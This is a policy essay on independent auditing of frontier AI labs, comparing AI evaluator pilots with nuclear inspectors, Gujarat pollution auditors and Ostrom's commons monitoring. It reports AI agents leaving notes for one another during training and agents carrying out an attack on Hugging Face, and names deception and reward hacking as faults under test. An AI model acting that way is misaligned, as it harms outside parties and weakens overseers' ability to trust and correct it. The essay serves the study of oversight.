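**Transluce's** *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests for model faults such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can read the models' raw reasoning, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and can run some of their own tests. They can also request more access, and will publicly report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. OpenAI can reject proposed team members over security, confidentiality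 or conflicts of interest.

Transluce can examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it cannot publish any results about internal-only models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take a dispute directly to this committee. The arrangement could therefore warn the board fairly well, but the public would remain uninformed about the models it is least able to observe by other means.

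**METR** will have more freedom than the other assessors to decide what to look for, but mostly within a single training run. It can sample the run's checkpoints and transcripts, and records of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, and can design its own searches and experiments. Training runs may be a good place to look, since OpenAI's agents were in them when they began leaving notes for one another in May. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. METR also intends to assess OpenAI's monitoring again, after outsiders stress-tested such systems at OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in the year.

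**Goodfire** is the hardest of the four to regard as an external monitor. It will analyse models' internals to help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work might do more to make OpenAI's models safer than any of the published assessments, but it wouldn't necessarily help the public check what OpenAI says.

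None of the pilots had published results by the end of November 2026, and Transluce had not yet started its pilot with OpenAI. The two organizations intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

On November 5, METR published a report on how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of new models. Boise State Public Radio said that the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation of the practice.

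### The distance between the pledge and the pilots

Transluce says its access to OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. That alone makes it hard to argue that the pilots fulfil Altman's pledge. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and included some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Both descriptions can be true, because an assessor may see a few very sensitive things without being able to look around the company freely.

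The critics object most to the limits on conversation. Sydney Von Arx asked people to imagine an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and had no access to Slack.

Apollo's terms also require it to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it, unless OpenAI has approved her in advance. A researcher without that approval therefore can't discuss a private worry in depth with Apollo's team without OpenAI knowing. After the October dismissals, many researchers may decide to say nothing.

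This could seriously hamper the assessors, because even a tip they can't publish may show them where to look, as it did for the auditor with 10,000 files. Under Apollo's terms, an approved employee could still give them such a tip, but OpenAI chooses which employees to approve.

Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, has also criticised the pilots. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* relays a post in which he wrote that they contradict Altman's pledge and treat auditors like contractors hired for particular tasks. Korbak has his own dispute with the company, but he knows how access for outsiders works there because he was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. His description fits Apollo's list of agreed claims well, but it fits METR's pilot less well because METR can set its own priorities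 within the run.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and to help establish good practice. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally.

The reply is partly fair. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic also acknowledges that the industry hasn't settled on standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. But several drafts already existed. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and Apollo published its principles for embedded evaluations in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published its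 own priorities and principles for outside assessments that month, including time for a developer to fix problems before the assessor publishes them.

More importantly, the lack of a standard doesn't explain why the access is narrower than Altman promised. OpenAI already knows what access its employees have, and could have started from that and listed exceptions, such as customer data. Instead, it seems for the most part to have started from nothing and listed permissions. An assessor with a list of permissions has to ask before she can follow up on something unexpected.

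METR's staff have near-employee access at Anthropic, which shows that a developer can offer more. This weakens the claim that employee-level access is impractical, though one arrangement doesn't prove that every developer could do the same with every assessor.

OpenAI's promise under the White House accord is easier to keep. The company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, as ITPro reported. OpenAI says the pilots support its commitments under the accord, and they plausibly meet this one. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and he worries that the company is retreating from that pledge. He still welcomes the pilots because OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to have any.

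### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have had something close to embedded assessors since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, stations resident inspectors at operating plants, usually at least two to a site. They live nearby and work at the plant every day. Federal regulations entitle them to the same immediate access as regular plant employees, provided they follow the same security and radiation rules. The plant must give them office space, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

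A resident inspector walks through the plant, visits the control room, sits in on planning meetings and reads the problem reports staff have filed since the previous day. Most of these reports are trivial, but after several months she knows which pump is always noisy and which repair the managers have postponed three times. She can also turn up at night, when fewer managers are around.

An assessor who works inside the company all year can catch short-lived problems much more easily than a visiting inspector. Suppose a fault is visible for ten days and could begin at any time of the year. An inspection team that visits for two weeks a year has only about a 6% chance of being there while the fault is visible. A resident assessor is almost certain to be there, although she still has to recognise the fault.

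Different OpenAI employees saw different warning signs over about seven weeks before the Hugging Face attack. A resident assessor who read every team's incident reports each morning might have connected these signs, even with less knowledge of each system than the people running it. The three researchers who came for six days arrived after the attack, so they could not have done this in time.

Inspectors can still miss serious problems even when they are on site every day. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years while the regulator had resident inspectors at the plant. The plant's operator later acknowledged that employees had given the regulator false information. Although the inspectors had the same access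 as employees, they still relied partly on what employees told them.

Resident inspectors may also grow too close to the people they inspect. They eat in the same canteen as the plant's staff, and may come to accept the staff's explanations because those explanations are usually right. The commission has therefore long limited an inspector's time at one site, normally to seven years, before moving her to another. It also bars its inspectors from owning shares in nuclear companies, and sends visiting specialists who are not used to the plant. A drawback of rotation is that each new inspector has to learn the plant's quirks, such as which pump is usually noisy.

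Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are too short for this kind of familiarity to be the main danger. Their staff may leave just as they begin to understand what is normal at OpenAI. If later assessments last for years, rotating the assessors could help, and OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But an AI company's assessors have a reason to stay on good terms with it that nuclear inspectors don't. Transluce will need OpenAI's agreement to return after its pilot ends, whereas the commission replaces a departing resident inspector whether or not the plant's operator liked her reports.

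## Who pays, chooses and edits external auditors

Auditors who depend on a developer's goodwill may play down or leave out a serious problem they find. Developers can influence outside auditors by paying them, choosing them, deciding whether they may return, and controlling what they publish.

An auditor who needs a developer's fee has a reason to keep the developer happy, even if nobody mentions the findings. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings helps, but the auditor may still want to win another contract or sell the developer something else.

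The choice of auditor can influence a report before any work starts. Suppose ten firms could audit a developer, and two are known for mild reports. If the developer hires one of those two, it doesn't need to put pressure on anyone, and the other eight learn that a reputation for mild reports brings in work.

Auditors who take no money may still depend on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected their judgement calls about what to write and redact in their report on the Hugging Face attack.

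A developer that controls publication can silence even an auditor who intends to be frank. It may cut a finding or withhold it until after a release, and an auditor who expects this may not bother to record the finding.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit, though it comes from audits of factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

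Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. Auditors needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years and could lose it for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

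The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- A lottery decided which auditor each plant got.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
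- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' repeat readings. Presumably the auditors had picked figures that would pass without attracting attention.

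Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this to roughly 5%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore probably came from better incentives rather than better auditors. Even under the new rules, though, suspiciously many particulate readings fell just below the limit.

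Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most heavily. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

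Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay had some effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of the other changes would work alone. For example, if plants had continued to choose their auditors, they could still have looked for lenient ones, even if a central pool had paid the fees.

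The regulator could also act on an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. American frontier developers don't face a regulator with comparable routine powers, so more truthful audits might change their behaviour less.

### A second reading for AI

Developers could copy the payment rule fairly easily by contributing to a fund that pays auditors a fixed fee. Assigning auditors by lottery would be harder because few organisations can audit frontier AI, and one with expertise in biology may not be able to examine a training run. But even a lottery among three biosecurity groups would stop a developer from always picking the most lenient one.

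The repeat readings are the hardest part to copy. Both teams in Gujarat measured the same chimney with the same technology, so large and consistent differences suggested that the auditor was at fault. But AI models can answer the same question differently each time. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that results vary for many more reasons once a test covers a whole system or several agents. A second team that finds a dangerous ability the first team missed may also simply be better at testing.

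Several methods could partly replace the second reading:

- **Rerunning tests.** The developer keeps a copy of the exact model, and a second team repeats a random sample of the auditor's tests with the same settings. This would catch invented or selectively reported numbers.
- **Rereading evidence.** A second auditor reads a random sample of the logs and records that the first one used, and writes down what she would have reported.
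- **Planting faults.** A third party hides known faults in some of the models or records, as in the auditing games, and counts how many the auditor reports. Since she can't tell planted faults from real ones, she can't safely leave any out.
- **Comparing reports.** The auditor sends her full report to an independent body before the developer sees it, and the body compares it with the published version.

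Only the last method would detect a finding the developer had removed, but it would miss one the auditor had been too timid to write down.

Checking 20% of the work may not be enough either. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten of her many readings, there was an 89% chance that the colleges would check at least one of them. An AI auditor who writes one report a year would have only a 20% chance of having it checked. A checking body would need to examine nearly every report, or sample many separate findings within each.

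### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly for work done by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. The money could help with the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives Accenture a reason to try to keep the appointment.

In December 2025, the two companies had already announced a multi-year partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, which included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. If Faculty reported publicly that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's consultants would have to explain this to customers they had encouraged to use it. Because of similar conflicts of interest, American law has since 2002 restricted the other services that accounting firms can sell to the public companies they audit.

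In Accenture's favour, it has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business much more easily than a small evaluator could. It also has a reputation to protect. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. But large accounting firms could have made the same arguments before their clients' scandals, and Faculty's managers may care more about their own unit's contract than about the parent company's total revenue.

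METR pays for its work at Anthropic from its own funds rather than taking payment from the company. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reported. METR says it also takes no money from AI companies' executives.

### The October talks on publication

In September, Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

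Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship.

OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

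Anthropic's reply partly confirms the story. A new evaluator must write reports that Anthropic approves before it can earn the right to publish freely. Its incentive to soften criticism is therefore strongest early on, before the public knows its work well. Anthropic may be right that new evaluators make more mistakes, but it could correct those mistakes without the right to block reports.

OpenAI's reply doesn't specify what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator that could bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A broad definition could cover almost any important finding about an unreleased model. Even edits that remove no facts can matter. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, although they stood by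 its findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

The negotiators also discussed having developers' staff watch embedded evaluators at work. This might prevent leaks, but an employee is unlikely to confide in an evaluator while a colleague listens.

The Financial Express opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests a better way to handle disputes. The developer could challenge errors and identify information that would be dangerous to release, and an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any major disagreement. For this to work, someone other than the developer would have to choose the reviewer.

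The table compares these arrangements with the two in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who decides whether she returns | Who controls the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant, for up to three years in a row | The auditor, who sends it to the plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | A central pool | The researchers, by lottery | The researchers, by lottery | The auditor, who sends it to the plant and the regulator |
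| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic, if Faculty counts as a new firm |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's own funders | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, judging by Anthropic's reply to Reuters |

### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have tried to set standards for themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, which Transluce describes on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. The forum's open letter followed in September 2026 and now has more than 200 signatories.

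The letter's conditions on ownership, other business and payment deal with conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants companies to embed several organisations and let them disclose disagreements with one another or with the company's staff. This could help with candour more directly, because an evaluator tempted to leave out a problem would have to worry that another might report it.

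In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent enough to set these rules. He traces much of their funding to donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and points out that people move between the evaluators and the industry. For example, the head of the evaluation group Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

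His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists gaps in AEF-1. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his example, a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister and sets up an evaluation group, funded by the charity of their father, who invested in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

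Disclosing job offers and donors' investments would be a small burden on evaluators, so these gaps seem worth closing. Banning everyone with past ties to a developer would be a larger one, because it would exclude many of the people who can test frontier models, having learned how at a developer. It is unclear which way donors would push, since those with shares in AI companies might prefer reassuring reports and those who fear AI might prefer alarming ones.

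Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address how the prospect of future access influences evaluators. Evaluators can promise not to be swayed by it, but only developers or the law can guarantee them access.

### Remedies and their objections

**Licensed private verifiers.** In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set goals for AI safety, license private bodies to make sure that developers meet them, and require developers to buy the services of one of these bodies. After the July hacking incidents, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued for a market of independent verifiers, pointing out that no independent institution had the job of finding such incidents. They also said the public knew about the incidents only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. This isn't quite right, because Hugging Face had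 disclosed the attack on it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

The auditors in the Gujarat experiment already had licences they could lose, and many of their reports were still false. This suggests that as long as developers choose and pay their verifiers, licensing may do little unless the government also rechecks the verifiers' work and is willing to strike some of them off.

If developers had to carry liability insurance for the harm they cause, insurers would want accurate audits because their own money would be at stake. They could choose the auditors and charge reckless developers higher premiums. But insurers have very little data on AI disasters, and some asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. Policies also cap payouts. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident causes $50 billion in damage, the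 insurer bears only 2% of the loss, so it has much too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Insurers also have no particular reason to publish what their auditors find.

**Pooled funding.** An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. The fund could be affordable, since four limited audits a year at each of six companies would cost $14.4 million at $600,000 per audit. The article proposes starting the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers. Those developers might collectively prefer lenient auditors, even if no single developer could reward one. Pooling the money also doesn't by itself settle who chooses the auditor.

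The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If it also assigned them to developers, it would be similar to the Gujarat scheme. The clearinghouse's independence would then be crucial, since a developer that gained influence over it would also influence every auditor.

**Government auditors.** A government can pay its own auditors and, if the law allows, send them in without the company's permission. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out who should audit which parts of advanced AI. It recommended that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical audits of models, especially those with grey-box or white-box access, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and safety claims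 are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public oversight could do governance audits, security audits and black-box tests more efficiently. A jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public auditors.

This division seems sensible, but the American government is far from doing its part. Its institute still relies on voluntary agreements with developers. According to TNW, a planned 90-day mandatory review of new models became a 30-day voluntary one. Semafor reported that the Trump administration then told a handful of companies it would not publish its framework for these reviews. Government auditors can therefore be independent of developers and still not be open with the public, and they may also face political pressure to favour a national champion.

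*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends brokering relationships between evaluators and AI companies, a more modest measure that could accompany any of these remedies. If a broker negotiated access on standard terms, each evaluator would depend less on a developer's goodwill.

### What laws and pledges require

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives signed on September 29, 2026, is the most prominent arrangement and the least detailed. It is one page long and contains no rules on how the independent reviews should work, according to Reuters. A developer could therefore choose and pay its auditor, edit the auditor's report, and still claim to honour the accord.

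The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories agree to test their riskiest models themselves and to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate them too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. They must also give the EU's AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, while leaving the evaluators in control of publication. The code therefore gives evaluators some protection against editing, but developers still appoint them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has refused. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act, whose rules for these models became enforceable in August 2026.

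In California, SB 53 makes the largest developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. Two other Californian bills from 2025 addressed auditors, but neither had become law by the end of that year. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and revoke the designation of any that lost their independence from the industry. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, which would have encouraged them to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment would help to expose dishonest auditors, but it wouldn't stop developers from choosing and paying their auditors.

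Illinois lawmakers have taken up outside audits in SB 315. An audit requirement can stop a developer from refusing to be audited, which none of the voluntary schemes can do, but it protects candour only if the developer can't pick a lenient auditor. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Freedman and Hadfield support.

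## Why users often monitor shared resources themselves

Under the old rules in Gujarat, factories chose their own auditors, and the people who lived with the pollution had no say. In many old irrigation systems, forests and pastures, by contrast, the monitors are farmers or villagers who lose something when a neighbour breaks the rules, or guards whom those people can dismiss.

### Common-pool resources and overuse

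Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) defines a common-pool resource as a natural or man-made system so large that it is difficult, though not impossible, to keep people from using it. One person's use also leaves less for others. Water that one farmer puts on a field is no longer available to another, unlike a weather forecast, which any number of farmers can use.

A resource system, such as a fishing ground, is different from what people take out of it, such as tonnes of fish. The system can last indefinitely as long as people take no more on average than it replaces.

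People often overuse shared resources. *Reformulating the Commons* describes the standard economic theory, in which each fisher considers only his own costs and revenues and ignores the effect of his catch on other fishers and on future stocks. In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin called this kind of problem "the tragedy of the commons." His example was a pasture open to all, where a herder gets the whole benefit of adding a cow but suffers only part of the harm from overgrazing.

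Ostrom illustrated the problem with two herders who share a pasture. Each earns 10 if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder is therefore better off by 1 if he overgrazes, whatever the other does, so both overgraze and earn nothing.

An outside agency could solve this by fining anyone who overgrazes. With a fine of 2, a herder who overgrazes beside a restrained neighbour earns 9 instead of 11, so he does better to limit his herd and earn 10. But if the agency sometimes misses overgrazers and sometimes fines restrained herders, the chance of a fine must be more than 50 percentage points higher for overgrazers to outweigh the gain of 1 from overgrazing. An agency that fined 70% of overgrazers and 30% of restrained herders would not deter overgrazing, even though it was right most of the time. Ostrom also complained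 that people who recommended such agencies paid little attention to what they would cost.

### The monitoring principle

Users of a shared resource could make and enforce rules themselves, but economic theory gave reasons to doubt that they would. A farmer who spends the night guarding a canal does the work alone, while everyone who depends on the canal benefits, so each farmer would prefer to leave the job to somebody else. Even if a group agrees on rules to prevent overuse, it faces much the same problem when it needs people to enforce them.

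Ostrom nevertheless found that users did much of the monitoring in mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and in irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of these arrangements was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. She looked for what they had in common and proposed eight design principles. The fourth is that monitors actively check the resource's condition and the users' behaviour, and are either users themselves or accountable to the users.

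Because she chose systems that had lasted, her cases can show how user monitoring works but not how often it fails. Later statistical and experimental studies have tested whether user monitoring makes success more likely.

The principle has two parts, that somebody monitors and that the monitor is a user or answers to the users. A forest patrolled by guards from a distant ministry fits only the first part. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, therefore assessed the two parts separately when they reviewed 91 studies of the principles. In a later version of the list, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, monitors need only be "at least partially" accountable.

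Monitoring people also differs from monitoring the resource itself, which Cox and colleagues call environmental monitoring. A harbour guard may confirm that every boat kept to its quota even as the fish stock collapses because the quotas are too high. A survey of the stock would show the decline but not whether anyone had cheated. Cox and colleagues cite a comparison of four American oyster fisheries in which the two that assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable, though four fisheries are too few to prove much.

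Users probably have a bigger advantage in monitoring people than in monitoring the resource itself. A farmer can easily see that his neighbour's gate is open, but he can't see how much water is left underground. Ostrom noted that users can learn the limits of a fishing ground or pasture through long experience, while understanding a groundwater basin may take expensive research by geologists and engineers. Users can hire these experts when they need them and decide for themselves what to do with the results.

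### Irrigators and village guards

When water is low in Valencia, in eastern Spain, the farms along a canal receive it in a fixed order. Each farmer can take what he needs as long as he doesn't waste any, but he misses his turn if he isn't ready when the water arrives. As his turn approaches, he therefore works near the canal, where he can easily watch the farmers ahead of him. He can also watch the ditch-riders, who patrol the canals and whose wages he helps to pay.

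In Murcia, each farmer has a fixed period in which to take water. Under this kind of rota, a farmer whose turn is ending would like a few more minutes, and the next farmer would like to start early. Ostrom pointed out that each deters the other just by being there.

Valencia's farmers also elect an official, called a syndic, to run their canal. He must farm land that the canal serves, so he needs the water too. Every Thursday the syndics hold a water court outside the city's cathedral, where farmers can challenge a neighbour, a ditch-rider or a syndic in front of other farmers. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

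Surviving records from Castellón, which had a similar system, show that officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest, so farmers monitored each other alongside the hired guards. The accuser received a third of each fine and the syndic received the remainder, although most fines were only a few pennies.

Ostrom estimated that Castellón's 1,000 or so irrigators had about 25,000 opportunities a year to take water illegally, compared with about 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Nobody knows how many thefts the guards missed, but even if they missed three out of four, the true rate would have been only about 3%.

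Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, has had a rule since 1517 that nobody may send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed over the winter. A local official could fine anyone who broke it and keep half the money. The villagers had to count the cows anyway, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent.

In Japan, some villages hired "detectives" who patrolled the common land in pairs on horseback. In others, all the eligible men took turns, and one village let anybody report a violation. The detectives could demand cash and sake from people they caught and keep it for their own entertainment, which the villagers considered perfectly proper. The village also confiscated whatever the offenders had gathered.

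The *zanjeras*, irrigation communities in the northern Philippines, rewarded their officials another way, by letting them farm plots at the far end of the canal, which the water reaches last. If farmers upstream took too much water, the officials' own crops would suffer.

### Four reasons it can work

Users already know things about one another that an outsider would have to find out. Farmers who share irrigation water, for example, know whose turn it is, and whether a man who took water early is a habitual thief or was about to lose his crop. This helps them recognise violations and choose suitable punishments. Ostrom argued that a small fine is often enough for someone who usually obeys the rules, while a large one could make him resentful and less willing to obey in future.

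Users can also share what they know. In Alicante, another Spanish irrigation system, the organisation in charge posted a notice outside the tavern showing how much water was in the reservoir and how much each irrigator had received, so farmers could check their neighbours' use.

Monitoring can take little extra effort for people who are already there. A farmer waiting for water can watch the man ahead of him with almost no extra effort. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, take turns at the best fishing sites, so the person most likely to notice a cheat is the one whose site the cheat has taken. Users can also choose rules that are easy to check. The Japanese villages closed their mountains except on certain dates, so a detective who met someone there on any other day could tell he was breaking the rules without measuring what he had cut. In a Peruvian system that Cox and colleagues describe, the farmers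 irrigate one section of land at a time, which saves water and lets everyone see who is using it.

A user may lose something personally if he doesn't monitor. When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, one who overruns his turn leaves less for the next, who then has a reason to object even if nobody pays him. By monitoring, a user also learns how many others are obeying the rules, a benefit Ostrom thought was easy to overlook. Many users are willing to obey as long as most of the others do, but don't want to be the only ones making sacrifices. A farmer who checks the canal and finds nothing wrong therefore has a better reason to keep obeying.

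The fourth advantage is accountability, which matters most when users hire a guard who loses nothing from violations. In Ostrom's cases, users could easily dismiss guards they caught neglecting their duties. Cox and colleagues cite a comparison of two forests in Nepal that both had hired guards. In one, the households that used the forest paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users didn't supervise them, and people were beginning to cut too much wood by the end of the study. The forests may have differed in other ways, but the example shows that living nearby doesn't by itself give users control over a guard.

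### An inspection game

Ostrom and Franz Weissing modelled theft and monitoring among irrigators in a chapter of *Game Equilibrium Models II* (1991). Their results depended on, among other things, the number of users, the gain from stealing and the reward for catching a thief. A much simpler game, with one user and one monitor, can show how some of these affect one another.

The user decides whether to break a rule, and the monitor decides whether to watch him. Neither knows what the other has chosen. The game uses five quantities:

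- *b* is what the user gains by breaking the rule.
- *F* is the fine he pays if the monitor catches him, in which case he also loses *b*.
- *c* is what it costs the monitor to watch.
- *a* is the probability that she catches a violation while watching.
- *r* is what she earns from each catch.

Suppose the monitor watches a fraction *w* of the time. She then catches a violation with probability *aw*, so the user's average gain from violating is (1 − *aw*)*b* − *awF*, or *b* − *aw*(*b* + *F*). He gains nothing by complying. He is therefore indifferent between the two when

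*w* = *b* / (*a*(*b* + *F*)).

Now suppose the user violates a fraction *v* of the time. Watching earns the monitor *avr* on average and costs her *c*. She is indifferent between watching and staying at home when

*v* = *c* / (*ar*).

At these two rates, neither can do better by changing behaviour alone, so the game is in equilibrium. If violations became rarer, the monitor would stop watching because it would no longer be worth her time, and the user would then violate more. If violations became more common, she would watch constantly and the user would stop violating.

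This equilibrium exists only if watching can be worthwhile for the monitor (*ar* > *c*) and constant watching would deter the user (*a*(*b* + *F*) > *b*).

The table gives three examples with invented numbers. All three use *b* = 1 and *F* = 9.

| Monitor | Cost of watching (*c*) | Chance of a catch (*a*) | Reward per catch (*r*) | Violation rate | Watching rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
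| Neighbour | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Guard with a large reward | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 60% | 20% |
| Guard with a small reward | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 0% |

The neighbour does better than the well-rewarded guard, although she earns half as much per catch and watches less often. Watching costs her less and she is better at recognising a violation, so watching is worthwhile for her even when violations are fairly rare. The guard's trips are worthwhile only when violations are much more common. If his reward is only 2, he would earn an average of 1 per trip even if the user violated every time, and each trip costs him 3. He therefore never watches, and the user always violates.

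In this model, local knowledge raises *a* and being nearby lowers *c*. The neighbour's reward can be the water she would otherwise have lost. If she is at the canal anyway, *c* may be close to zero. At *c* = 0.04, the violation rate falls to 1%. This shows that a rota could achieve a rate similar to Castellón's low rate of recorded theft without large rewards, but it doesn't explain Castellón's rate, because the other numbers are invented.

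Larger fines don't reduce violations in this game, because the fine, *F*, doesn't appear in the formula for the violation rate. A larger fine initially discourages the user. But with fewer violations to catch, the neighbour has less reason to watch, so she watches less until violating is as attractive as before. If the fine rises from 9 to 19, the user still violates 25% of the time, but the neighbour watches only 6.25% of the time instead of 12.5%. The community saves some effort on monitoring but doesn't get better compliance.

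The result changes if the monitor keeps part of the fine, as the official in Törbel did. Suppose the neighbour's only reward for monitoring is half the fine. Raising the fine from 9 to 19 then raises her reward from 4.5 to 9.5. This gives her more reason to watch, so violations fall from about 28% to 13%.

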